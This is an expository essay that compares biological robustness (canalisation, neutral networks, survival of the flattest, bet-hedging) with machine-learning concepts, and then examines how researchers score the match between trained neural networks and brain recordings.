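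Adversarial inputs are the hardest to match with a biological equivalent. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes them as test examples carefully altered to make a model misclassify them. A cuckoo's egg that resembles the host's eggs similarly fools the host bird, but natural selection produced that resemblance by trial and error, whereas an engineer can calculate the most damaging change from the network's own weights. Human vision is also susceptible to designed changes. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), researchers used image networks trained to resist misleading changes to design limited alterations to photographs, which shifted people's choices towards a category the researchers had picked.

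### Canalisation and stable states

In 1942 Waddington, who later drew the landscape of valleys, coined the term canalisation. He had noticed that the normal members of a species vary less in appearance than most mutants do, although their genes and living conditions differ. He concluded that development buffers the effects of such differences. *Canalization and Control in Automata Networks* explains that in modern models each valley corresponds to an attractor, a stable configuration of the gene network to which the system returns after a small disturbance.

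Even a single gene that activates itself shows this. Let its activity s range from −1 (off) to 1 (fully on), and let each time step replace s with tanh(2s), where 2 is the strength of the gene's influence on itself. The activity settles at 0.958 or −0.958. If noise lowers it from 0.958 to 0.3, the next four steps bring it to 0.54, 0.79, 0.92 and 0.95. If noise lowers it below zero, it settles at −0.958, the off state.

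The same curve also protects against some mutations. A mutation that weakens the influence from 2 to 1.8 lowers the on state only to 0.933. Below a strength of 1, however, both stable states disappear and the activity always decays to zero.

A denoising autoencoder, which receives a corrupted copy of each input and must reproduce the clean one, can follow exactly this rule. Suppose the clean inputs are single numbers, 1 or −1 equally often, and the corruption adds Gaussian noise with variance σ². The output with the lowest average squared error is tanh(x/σ²), where x is the corrupted number. When σ² is 0.5, this is tanh(2x).

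The two systems therefore share their mathematics, but the number 2 has a different origin in each. Training sets it to suit the noise in the data, whereas a gene's influence on itself could have any strength for any reason. The gene's feedback also acts repeatedly, while the autoencoder gives one answer, so the best strength for holding a state may differ from the best strength for a single correction. Anyone who proposes that selection tuned a gene as a denoiser should measure the noise and calculate the best strength for the gene's task before comparing it with the actual strength.

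### Neutral networks and flat minima

A neutral network is a set of genotypes that all produce the same phenotype and are connected by single mutations. It is not a neural network, despite the similar name. Biologists developed the idea with RNA, a single-stranded relative of DNA that folds into shapes. Among RNA molecules of 30 letters that use only G and C, about 10% of the shapes are common, yet over 93% of the sequences fold into one of them, according to *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*. Jörg, Martin and Wagner (2008), in *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed*, add that in the few molecular cases studied, phenotypes with larger neutral networks are both more robust and more evolvable. A lineage can move across a large network without losing its function, and different parts of the network are one mutation away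 from different new phenotypes.

Andreas Wagner and his colleagues looked for the same pattern in gene circuits. *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology* (Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner, 2007) defines a circuit as viable if it takes the genes from a fixed starting pattern of activity to a fixed final one. Among circuits of 20 genes with 200 links, only about five in a billion were viable. Despite their rarity, nearly all viable circuits formed one connected network. The researchers also listed all 37,338 viable circuits among 63 million five-gene circuits, and a random walk that changed one link at a time reached every one.

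They measured a circuit's robustness as the share of its one-link variants that were still viable, which ranged from 0.3% to 98%. Circuits that tolerated mutations also tended to tolerate changes in the starting pattern, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. A lineage could therefore move from a fragile circuit to a robust one without losing its function, though this doesn't show that real lineages do so.

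The closest idea in machine learning is the flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. If the loss has curvature h near the best value of a weight, random noise of variance σ² in that weight raises the average loss by about ½hσ², so training with such noise favours solutions with a small h. In a population, mutation can act as the noise.

An appendix to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) sets up the calculation with bell curves for both fitness and mutation. If a typical mutation moves a single trait by 1 unit, a fitness peak with a height of 1.4 and a width of 1 supports a long-run growth factor of only 0.87 per generation, because so many mutants fall off its sides. A peak with a height of 1 and a width of 10 supports 0.95, so the lineage on the lower peak takes over, an outcome biologists call survival of the flattest.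 If mutations are a tenth as large, the lineage on the narrow peak takes over instead, with a growth factor of 1.33 compared with 0.995 on the wide one.

The outcome therefore depends on a high mutation rate or large mutations, and *Evolutionary dynamics, evolutionary forces, and robustness* adds strong selection as a condition. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) derives the same effect for parabolic fitness peaks and points out that a population on a very high but steep peak can go extinct.

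Machine-learning researchers also treat flatness as a possible sign that a network will generalise. *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (2026) lists this link among the similarities between loss and fitness landscapes. But a genotype that tolerates mutations will not necessarily cope with a new climate. *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* provides some evidence that one process can favour both kinds of tolerance. In its simulation, each of 128 individuals met a randomly chosen environment in every generation. This population contained more generalists, and more genotypes whose mutations had little effect on fitness, than one that evolved in the average environment. The genotypes had only eight letters, and generalists had lower average fitness by design, so the result is only a reason to look for the effect in real populations.

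### Three explanations for robustness to mutation

Organisms may withstand mutations because selection favoured that ability directly, because selection favoured another trait that also produced it, or because networks of this kind are often robust anyway.

Direct selection works because robust parents have fewer defective offspring, but the advantage is usually tiny. If harmful mutations hit a gene in one in 100,000 offspring, complete protection adds at most 0.00001 to fitness. In a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene, chance tends to outweigh fitness differences smaller than about 1/(2N), so this advantage would have little effect in populations much smaller than 50,000. *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* raises a related difficulty for large genomes, where a mutation that protects one small part brings a smaller benefit.

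Protecting many genes at once brings a larger benefit. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, van Nimwegen and colleagues showed that a large population gathers in the best-connected parts of its neutral network. Suppose only genotypes A, B and C work, and mutation connects A to B and B to C. A single lineage that wanders at random spends a third of its time at each. In a large population with frequent mutation, B's share rises to 41%, because B has two working neighbours and the others have one.

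Bloom, Lu and colleagues tested this with an enzyme in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007). In every generation they introduced an average of 1.4 mutations per gene and kept only variants with at least 75% of the original enzyme's activity. One population had 435 variants per generation and ran for 15 generations. In 22 other lines, they tested one variant at a time for 25 generations. Afterwards, 50% of random mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39% from the single-variant lines. The proteins from the large population were also more stable, which helps a protein tolerate mutations.

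The requirement and the mutation rate were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence for direct selection, though the researchers ran the large population only once. They estimate that the effect should occur in many viruses and some bacteria, but not in humans or other multicellular organisms, whose populations produce too few mutations per generation.

Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, found that robustness cannot evolve under "house of cards" mutation, in which a mutant's fitness is unrelated to its parent's. The offspring of a robust parent then do no better than other offspring.

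#### Selection for stable development

Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, tested the second explanation by simulating 500 individuals, each with a network of ten genes. Development repeated the network's calculation until the gene activities settled, and a network that had not settled within 100 steps died. The population began as copies of one random network. For 400 generations the networks mated at random, and about one offspring in ten had a mutation that replaced a regulatory weight with a new random number. The researchers ran four versions:

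1. Strong selection for the founder's pattern of gene activity.
2. Weaker selection for that pattern.
3. No selection for any pattern, provided that development settled.
4. The same, except that each pair of parents kept producing offspring until one settled, so pairs with many failures had no disadvantage.

In all four, the average effect of a mutation on the final pattern shrank within a few generations. Canalisation therefore did not require selection for a particular body, which had been the usual explanation.

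The density of the wiring also mattered. Networks with 75% of the possible connections ended up the least sensitive to mutation, followed by those with 40% and then those with 14%. In the densest group, the share of mutations that left development stable rose from 73% to 95% as the networks evolved. But dense random networks weren't especially robust before they evolved, so dense wiring alone doesn't explain the result.

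A later study found that robustness evolves under narrower conditions. In *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks*, Rünneburger and Le Rouzic (2016) simulated 5,000 individuals with six genes for 10,000 generations, and repeated the simulation 200 times. When selection favoured half-on activity in two of the genes, those two stayed fragile. A typical mutation changed their activity by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.004 for the four genes free to evolve. Genes selected to be fully on or fully off became very robust. Populations with no selected pattern also became very robust, which agrees with Siegal and Bergman.

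The difference arises because the response curve flattens near its ends. In this model, a small change in regulation moves a gene that is half on about 25 times as far as one that is 99% on. Siegal and Bergman used a curve so steep that genes were nearly always fully on or off, which favours robustness, although they report similar results for other steepnesses. Rünneburger and Le Rouzic also found that the rate and size of mutations mattered far more than the density of connections. They attributed the robustness to genes that no longer influenced the selected ones and to spare regulators that could take over from one another.

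#### How much comes from structure

Testing the third explanation requires a null model, a set of networks that do the job equally well but never evolved. Kaneko and Kikuchi (2020) built one in *Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype*, using networks of 32 genes and 80 links. They defined fitness as the difference in an output gene's activity between when an input signal was on and when it was off. Only about one random network in 10¹⁶ came close to the maximum fitness, so they used a sampling method from physics designed to find rare cases.

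At fitness levels up to about 0.5, evolved and randomly sampled networks were equally robust. Near maximum fitness, the sampled networks most often had 15 essential links, meaning links whose removal ruined the response, while the evolved networks most often had 3. The sampled networks could usually lose any one of their other 65 links without ruining the response, so the kind of network accounted for much of the robustness. Evolution then removed most of the remaining weak points.

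Experiments on living organisms have not separated the explanations as cleanly. Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, found that genes that protect yeast from environmental or random changes also protect it about equally well from mutations. Selection for coping with the environment could therefore have produced robustness to mutation as a side effect. But a flat stretch in a response curve would also protect against changes in a gene's activity, whatever their cause.

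*Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness* gives an example of such a curve. Researchers varied the dose of *Fgf8*, a signalling gene that vertebrate embryos need. Some genotypes were more robust because they lay on a flatter part of the curve relating dose to body form, not because their gene activity varied less. This explains how the robustness arises, but selection might still have moved the normal dose to the flat part.

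### The paradox of robustness

Protection against failure can make the protected parts worse. Suppose a vital part fails 1% of the time, and its failure is fatal. If the organism acquires a second copy that does the same job, and the copies fail independently, both fail 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time.

Now a mutation doubles one copy's failure rate to 2%. Without the second copy, the mutation would have lowered fitness by 0.01. With the second copy, the chance that both fail rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so fitness falls by only 0.0001. In a population of 1,000, the threshold 1/(2N) is 0.0005, so selection can barely act against the mutation and chance decides whether it spreads. In a population of 100,000, the threshold is 0.000005, and selection would usually remove the mutation.

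In the smaller population, the decay could go further, with the weakened copy reaching a failure rate of 6% before the total added risk of death came to 0.0005. If a lineage then lost the good copy, its members would die 6% of the time, compared with 1% before the lineage had any backup, so the second copy, which began as an improvement, is now necessary.

Frank (2007) calls this the paradox of robustness in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, but thinks accumulating mutations usually contribute less to it than selection for parts that take less energy to make. If the energy saved by using the part that fails 2% of the time is worth 0.001 in fitness, an organism without a backup gains 0.001 but loses 0.01, so selection acts against the part. With the backup, the loss is only 0.0001, and the net gain of 0.0009 is enough for selection to favour the less reliable part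 even in a population of 1,000.

His model applies this to a receptor that must respond to one molecule and ignore similar ones. A delay between binding and signalling gives the wrong molecules time to fall off. As false signals became more harmful, the best delay grew longer, and the receptor itself ended up less able to tell the molecules apart than it would have been with a fixed delay.

In *Robustness and complexity*, Frank (2023) admits that compelling biological examples of protection leading to a decline in a system's parts are hard to find, because one would have to trace when the protection arose and what happened to the parts afterward. His best example is computer storage. Once engineers learned to spread copies of data over many disks, they could build reliable systems from cheap disks that failed more often.

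The protein Hsp90 helps other proteins fold. Impairing it in fruit flies revealed a great deal of hidden genetic variation, as expected if Hsp90 had allowed flaws in other proteins to accumulate. But Siegal and Bergman caution against concluding that Hsp90 exists to aid future evolution, since this effect may simply follow from its role in development.

Frank suggests that gene networks may have so many connections because they accumulated layers of protection, each hard to remove. If so, the large networks that he expects to generalise well grew partly because their parts decayed. Large artificial networks don't have this history, because an engineer chooses their size before training.

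### Noise that helps and noise that nobody chose

Engineers add noise during training, choose how much, and normally switch it off when they use the network. They can test whether the noise helped by training a second network without it.

Cells cannot eliminate their molecular noise, and reducing it takes many more molecules. If a cell makes and destroys a protein's molecules in independent random events and has 100 of them on average, the number typically varies by √100 = 10, or 10%. Reducing this to 5% takes an average of 400 molecules. An experimenter can raise or lower the noise but can't remove it, and its presence is no evidence that it does anything useful.

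In bet-hedging, by contrast, variation among offspring is the adaptation, as with the desert plant that divides its seeds between wet and dry years, or with seed dormancy. Suppose good and bad years are equally common. Each seed that sprouts leaves 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while 90% of dormant seeds survive either kind of year. If all of a plant's seeds sprout, they leave five seeds each on average, but its line dies out in the first bad year. If 45% sprout, the number of seeds is multiplied by about 5.0 in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, so in the long run it grows by a factor of √(5.0 × 0.5), or nearly 1.6, per year.

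This plant looks far from robust if we measure single seeds, because seeds with the same genes in the same soil behave differently. But that variety allows the lineage to survive a drought. The random draw in a variational autoencoder also produces varied outputs, but their later success or failure does not reward the variety.

Researchers can distinguish bet-hedging from unavoidable noise by checking whether the amount of variation suits the environment. In the seed example, the best share of seeds to sprout is 45% when half the years are good and 89% when nine in ten are. Plants from reliable climates should therefore have fewer dormant seeds than plants from erratic ones, and the difference should persist after several generations in the same greenhouse. If dormancy were only a result of noisy chemistry, we would not expect it to vary with climate.

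## Comparing a trained network's representations with an organism's

Biologists can show an animal and a trained network the same pictures and compare their internal activity. A close match seems to be better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar behaviour is, but how much better depends on whether the activity counts as a representation and on how researchers score the match.

### Information that a brain contains but may not use

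Suppose a volunteer in a brain scanner looks at striped patterns that tilt left or right. A program called a decoder learns from some of the recordings which activity goes with which tilt, then guesses the tilt for the rest. If its guesses beat chance, the activity carries information about tilt. Researchers often conclude that the activity also represents tilt. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the assumption behind this conclusion the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false, because researchers rarely know which information a decoder relies on.

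The main example is V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. Neurons there that prefer the same tilt sit together in columns about 2 millimetres across. The scanner usually averages activity over blocks larger than that, so it should blur the columns together, yet decoders can still read the tilt. They may rely on slight unevenness in how the blocks sample the columns, a bias in V1's large-scale map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the striped patch. If the edges are responsible, the decoder isn't using the columns. Decoders also read the direction of motion better from V1 than from the motion areas called MT+, although most MT+ neurons respond to direction and fewer than half of V1 neurons do.

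Features of the world also tend to occur together. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate the problem with a search for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples. Suppose 50 of 100 apples are ripe, and that 45 of the ripe ones are red and 45 of the unripe ones are green. From a neuron that responds only to red, an observer can guess ripeness correctly 90 times in 100. Pohl and colleagues define the sensitivity of a response r to a feature s as

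sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

where I(s;r) is their mutual information and H(s) is the average number of bits it takes to specify the feature. Here H(s) is 1 bit and I(s;r) is 0.53 bits, so the sensitivity is 0.53. Among the green apples alone, however, the neuron's response never changes, and the same is true among the red ones. With colour held fixed, the sensitivity to ripeness is zero.

Testing whether an organism uses a representation takes an intervention, as with the gap proteins in the fly. In monkeys, electrically stimulating neurons in area MT that prefer one direction of motion biases the animal's reports towards that direction. Damage to MT selectively impairs the perception of motion. These results support the claim that the monkey uses MT's activity as a representation of motion.

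The evidence is less clear for LIP, an area further along the same pathway. While a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, LIP activity builds up with the evidence, so an observer can follow the decision as it forms. But *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* describes an experiment in which silencing LIP had no effect on such judgements, though it did change which target monkeys picked when they were free to choose. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* notes that other experiments found a bias towards one side. Finding no effect isn't conclusive, because other areas may take over. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports that monkeys get worse at first and then recover.

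How the brain uses a representation also determines what counts as a mistake. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. If a brain area responds to both faces and outlets, an observer could describe it as correctly signalling "face or outlet". The response to the outlet is an error only if the area's job is to recognise people. Baker and colleagues point out that decoding with a simple weighted sum can show that information is in a format the brain could use, but not that the brain uses it. They say the same limit applies to representational similarity analysis, one of the two standard ways to compare networks with brains.

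### Brette's objection to neural codes

A more radical objection is that it is misleading to say the brain contains codes at all. The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues this in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), which appeared in print in 2019 with more than twenty replies. He accepts that neural activity corresponds to features of the world, but denies that this correspondence makes the activity a representation or describes how the activity causes behaviour.

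One of Brette's examples is the heart. Its cells fire faster when a person runs faster, so an observer can decode running speed from them, but few people would say that the heart encodes running speed. In *Neural coding* (2019), his response to the replies, Brette argues that people confuse decoding with encoding when they talk about the brain. The experimenter knows both the stimulus and the spikes and can match them, but the animal has only the spikes. A code needs a reader who already knows what the symbols stand for, and a reader inside the head would need representations of its own, which would need another reader, and so on without end.

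Brette also objects to how the coding picture treats causes. Parts of a brain affect one another continuously, and the animal's movements change what it senses next. He compares this to a system of gears, in which no single part causes the outcome. He calls the coding picture a "bureaucratic model of the brain" because it treats the brain as agents passing information along a chain of command.

Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, agrees that nobody inside the head reads a code, but thinks it harmless to call activity in sensory pathways a code. Claude Shannon's theory of communication is about how faithfully a signal is transmitted, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret it. Harnad challenges Brette to name a substantial ability that scientists can't explain if they keep using the word. He adds that Brette's preferred term, "neural representation", raises the same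 question of who the representation is for.

Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, defend explaining a brain by giving its parts separate functions, just as biologists say that the heart's function is to circulate blood even though the goals it serves belong to the whole animal. They also argue that a system full of loops can consist of many one-way steps, each of which a researcher can study as encoding or decoding. *Modest and immodest neural codes* (2019) argues that Brette's case works against the codes that neuroscientists attribute to neurons, but not against "modest" codes that neurons may learn themselves. It predicts, however, that modest codes will explain only a limited amount.

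Brette concedes that it is reasonable to ask how much information gets through the optic nerve, since the nerve is a narrow channel between the eye and the brain. He doubts that the idea extends beyond the senses to categories such as "tree", which the mind may construct instead of receiving.

None of these replies depends on the decoder's dictum, and neither does a comparison with a trained network. Engineers know every connection in a network and can alter any unit, so they can check which activity the later layers use. It is much harder to find out which activity the brain uses, and most studies that compare networks with brains don't test this.

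### Linear prediction

In linear prediction, a researcher shows the same images to an animal and a network. For each recorded neuron, the researcher finds the weighted sum of the network's unit activations that best matches the neuron's responses to a training set of images, then tests how well that sum predicts its responses to new images.

Suppose a layer has two units, u₁ and u₂, and 3u₁ + u₂ best matches a certain neuron. The table gives the results for four new images.

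| Image | u₁ | u₂ | Predicted spikes | Recorded spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The squared errors add up to 3. The recorded responses average 5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 26. R² is therefore 1 − 3/26, or about 0.88, so the network explains about 88% of the variation in the neuron's responses. Real layers have thousands of units, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

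Very different networks can get similarly high scores. Suppose a second network has units v₁ = u₁ + u₂ and v₂ = u₁ − u₂. Neither unit behaves like u₁ or u₂, but 2v₁ + v₂ equals 3u₁ + u₂, so this network gets the same score. A third network could have u₁, u₂ and a thousand units that respond to things that don't affect the neuron. With enough training images, the fit would give those units weights near zero, and the score would hardly change. Linear prediction measures whether the neuron's response can be recovered from the layer's units, which is decoding in the opposite direction, from network to brain.

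### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis uses no fitted weights in its standard form. It compares which images each system treats as alike.

Suppose three neurons respond to a picture of a cat with 1, 2 and 3 spikes, to a dog with 1, 3 and 2, and to a car with 3, 2 and 1. The dissimilarity of two pictures is 1 minus the correlation between their patterns. The cat and dog patterns have a correlation of 0.5, so their dissimilarity is 0.5. The cat and car patterns have a correlation of −1, so their dissimilarity is 2. The researcher then calculates the dissimilarities between the same pictures for a network layer, which can have any number of units.

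| Pair | Dissimilarity in the brain | Dissimilarity in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cat and car | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Dog and car | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The score is the correlation between the two columns, here 0.84. A real study has many more pairs, since 100 images already give 4,950.

The columns don't show why two images are alike. If the animals in the photographs stand on grass and the cars on tarmac, a network that sorts by background can match a brain that sorts by object. Photographs of animals on tarmac and cars on grass would distinguish the two.

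Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, built a simulation in which the properties each system represents are known. Every stimulus has five properties: horizontal position, vertical position, size, angle and colour. The simulated brain keeps all five. One model keeps only the two positions, and another keeps only the other three. Canonical correlation analysis, a standard score based on the best-matching combinations of units in two systems, gave 0.99 to both models and to a third that kept all five properties. Representational similarity analysis gave the partial models 0.57 and 0.72, compared with 0.97 for the full one. A researcher could tell from these lower scores that something was missing, but not which properties.

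Kamitani's alternative takes one kind of stimulus change at a time, such as a shift to the left, and tests whether it leads to corresponding changes in the brain and the model. Lower scores mean a closer match, and 0 is perfect. The model that kept position scored 0.02 on the two position properties and about 0.57 on the others, no better than a random model. The other partial model showed the reverse. In scans of five people who viewed photographs, the match with three vision networks was closest for the difference between living and non-living things, with a score of 0.39 where chance is 1. Low-level visual properties matched best between early visual areas and shallow layers.

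### Scores that rose and then fell

Daniel Yamins and colleagues established this field in 2014. They trained networks to recognise objects and found that the units responded to images similarly to neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict the neurons' responses. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped that part of the brain. It also raised the hope that building better classifiers would also produce better models of vision.

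For some years, networks that classified images more accurately also matched monkey neurons better. Brain-Score, an online benchmark, plots this match against accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The match improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy, when the best explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, the match worsened as accuracy rose.

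Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal with another set of recordings, from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural scenes. They tested hundreds of networks from a public library of standard implementations. About 30% of the networks recognised objects as accurately as people, and four were more accurate. One of the four, released in 2023, matched the neurons only about as well as a network from 2019.

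The researchers suspect that the most accurate networks rely on different features from primates. In an online game, people marked the parts of a picture they thought identified the object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The match again rose with accuracy and then fell. The closest network, trained to resist misleading pixel changes, captured about half of the variation in people's marks. More accurate networks relied more on features such as background textures, and even on labels in the picture.

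The researchers partly countered this trend by training networks to recognise objects using the regions that people had marked, which significantly improved the match with monkey neurons. This shows that networks of this type can model vision better than the most accurate ones do. But the improved networks learned from human data as well as from the task, so their match with the brain is weaker evidence that the task alone produces brain-like vision.

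The original rise also didn't show that accuracy itself made the networks more brain-like, because they differed in design, training images and size as well. Among the less accurate networks, the match to the neurons depended on accuracy and on the amount of training data. Among the more accurate ones, none of the design or training features that Linsley and colleagues examined explained which networks matched the neurons better.

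### Different networks with equal scores

If very different networks match the brain equally well, we can't tell from their scores which one works like the brain. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who watched short videos. A family of networks that learn from unlabeled videos had the highest overall scores. For most brain areas, however, several other networks did about equally well, including one that had learned to match pictures with captions and one that had learned the three-dimensional layout of scenes.

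A score also needs a reference for comparison. Höfling and colleagues used how well one person's brain activity predicted another's. On linear prediction, the best networks equalled or beat this reference in almost every brain area. But a single person's scan is noisy and so predicts poorly, and the reference was substantially higher when the researchers averaged the scans of the other nine people. On representational similarity analysis, the networks did not show the same signs of having reached a ceiling.

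The researchers then looked at how brain areas relate to one another. Suppose one person's V1 activity predicts another person's V1 with a score of 1.0, the next area with 0.8 and a motion area with 0.3. A network layer might score 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 on the same three areas. The layer predicts the motion area better than it predicts V1, which a real V1 doesn't do because later areas respond to more complex features. Its V1 score alone would make it look like a better model of V1 than it is.

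These profiles were very consistent across people and differed between brain areas. No network matched them as well as another human brain did, and networks with the best standard scores often matched them poorly. The video networks that led the overall ranking failed this profile test for most areas. When Höfling and colleagues required a network to do well on both measures, only a few candidates remained for most areas. The profile test can rule out networks that tie on the standard score, but passing it would still be only correlational evidence.

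Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, used brain scans of eight people who saw the same 515 photographs several times to compare trained networks with copies of the same design whose weights were still random. In some cases, the trained and untrained networks predicted the brain's responses about equally well, so prediction accuracy in those cases can't be evidence that the brain and the network learned the same thing.

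Nakamura and colleagues could still tell the two apart by checking which parts of the brain's response each network predicted. They first identified the patterns of activity in a brain area that recurred when a person saw the same picture again. On average, three such patterns accounted for 89% of the reproducible response. Networks with nearly identical overall scores recovered these patterns to different degrees.

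### Accurate prediction by a different route

Some networks are trained on recordings from a brain, which can make them excellent predictors of neural activity. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied a leading example, which predicts the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex from the video the mouse is watching. They tested its units as a physiologist would test neurons, by showing the network moving stripes and dots, and compared the responses with those of real mice.

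The network's first layers contained many units that stayed strongly active whatever the stimulus, unlike anything in the mouse's retina. Its middle stage, which has feedback loops, most resembled the mouse's V1. Near the end, the network had many specialised groups of nearly identical units, and it fitted each mouse neuron with a weighted sum of them. Across the whole population, the outputs were arranged similarly to V1, but many individual units responded only briefly, unlike V1 neurons. Bertram and colleagues call the network a "partial digital twin".

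Looking inside such a network can still be useful. Linsley and colleagues describe networks trained to predict the responses of cells in the salamander's retina. Researchers examined the networks' units and found mechanistic explanations for poorly understood behaviour in the real cells, such as how they anticipate a moving object. Further experiments could test these explanations as hypotheses about the retina. A network that predicts well also helps researchers choose which images to show an animal, whether or not it works as the brain does.

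### Testing the scoring method itself

In model recovery, researchers test whether a scoring method can identify the right model by applying it to data that a known model has produced. Avitan and Golan (2025) did this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using 20 vision networks and 4.5 million human judgements. In each judgement, a person saw three photographs and chose the odd one out.

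A network can make the same choice from its similarity scores. Suppose it gives the cat and dog a similarity of 2, and gives the car a similarity of 0 to each. The probability that it picks the car is e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁰), or about 79%. Avitan and Golan first fitted a weighted transformation of each network's units to the human choices. They also adjusted the randomness to match people, who agree with one another only about two-thirds of the time. The test then had four steps:

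1. Choose one of the 20 networks and use it to generate artificial choices.
2. Fit all 20 networks to those choices from scratch, including the one that made them.
3. Test each on new photographs and record which predicts best.
4. Repeat with every network as the source, and with 30 different samples of photographs.

Guessing would identify the network that produced the data 5% of the time. The scoring did much better, but its success levelled off below 80%, even with millions of simulated choices. The mistakes were systematic, with some networks tending to score best on data that others had produced. Avitan and Golan trace the errors mainly to the fitting, which changes each network's pattern of similarities and so makes the networks less distinct. More flexible fitting improves the prediction of human choices but makes it harder to tell which network is right.

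This was a favourable test, because the right network was always among the candidates. Avitan and Golan also describe an earlier study by Han and colleagues, who used noiseless activity from networks in place of brain recordings. When the true network was among the candidates, a similarity measure without fitted weights ranked it highest, and linear prediction identified most networks. When the true network was missing, as it always is in a comparison with a real brain, the similarity measure did not distinguish well even between two broad families of network design.

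Before ranking networks by how well they match a brain, researchers should run a recovery test with the same number of images and the same amount of noise as the real experiment. If the test identifies the right network only 60% of the time, a narrow win in the real data is weak evidence. It also helps to choose images on which the candidates make different predictions, because only those images can distinguish them.

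### Grid cells and the choices of the modeller

A trained network can also resemble the brain because of choices its designers made. Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus that fire when an animal reaches any of a set of evenly spaced places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Several groups trained networks to track their position from their own movements and found units with similar lattices. It therefore seemed that brains have grid cells because they are a good solution to the problem of navigation.

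In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained many such networks with different settings and found that they often learned to track their position without developing lattices. The lattices depended on the modeller's choices, especially the form of the output the network had to produce. They appeared when the output consisted of artificial "place cells", each with a preferred location and a ring of inhibition around it. The width the modeller chose for these cells also affected the lattice's spacing.

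The task alone therefore didn't produce the grid cells, but the earlier networks did show that training can produce lattices under certain conditions. Explaining the brain's grid cells this way would require showing that the brain meets the same conditions, for instance that its place cells have the required ring of inhibition.

### What task-trained networks can explain

The best defence of these comparisons is that a network trained on a task may show why the brain works as it does, rather than how it works. The argument is that any system that has to do the task well will tend to arrive at the same solution. This doesn't require the brain to learn by backpropagation, or its neurons to correspond one to one with the network's units.

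The argument relies on what its supporters call the contravariance principle, which holds that a hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one. Many rules can separate ten photographs of cats from ten of dogs, including one based on the colour of the carpet. Far fewer work for millions of photographs taken in any light and from any angle. If the task is hard enough, two systems that do it well should resemble each other. The main evidence is Yamins's result, in which a network trained without brain data matched the brain.

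The fall in scores at high accuracy is a problem for this argument. Networks that do better on a demanding task should have fewer solutions open to them, yet their solutions became less like the brain's. One answer is that sorting internet photographs into categories isn't the task that shaped primate vision. Linsley and colleagues want to train networks using images and learning principles closer to those of animals. Their proposal keeps the idea that harder tasks leave fewer solutions but changes the task. It needs new predictions, because otherwise researchers could blame any bad match on the wrong task.

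Höfling and colleagues suggest another explanation for the early success. Natural images have strong regularities, such as edges and smooth surfaces, and both brains and networks may adapt to these whatever their task. If networks trained on many different tasks all develop units that respond to edges, the images explain those units better than any one task does. A similar score could then reflect common features of the images even if the brain and the network solve the task in different ways.

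A study can distinguish these possibilities if it changes one thing at a time. For a claim that a task explains a feature of the brain, the researcher could train:

- several networks on the task from different random starting weights, to see whether the feature appears reliably;
- networks of the same design on other tasks with the same images, to see whether the task matters;
- networks of the same design on the same task with different images, to see whether the images matter;
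- networks with other output formats and layer sizes, to see whether the feature survives arbitrary design choices.

The comparison should also include networks with random weights, because they show how much of the match comes from the design. If the feature appears only with the proposed task and remains when the design changes, the task is a good explanation for it. Höfling and colleagues' collection included 26 networks that come close to differing only in task, with the same basic design and the same four million indoor scenes. All 26 matched the brain less well than the other networks did, which suggests that a narrow range of images or something else they share limited the match. *Only Brains Align with Brains* also cites an earlier study by Conwell and colleagues in which the variety of training images was the most consistent influence on the match.

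Researchers would have to intervene in both the brain and the network to support the stronger claim that they use the same mechanism. Stimulating MT neurons that prefer leftward motion makes a monkey report leftward motion more often. If a network's units play the same role, raising the activity of those that prefer leftward motion should bias the network's answers by a similar amount, and silencing them should impair its judgement of motion but not of colour. Few studies that report alignment scores include this kind of test.

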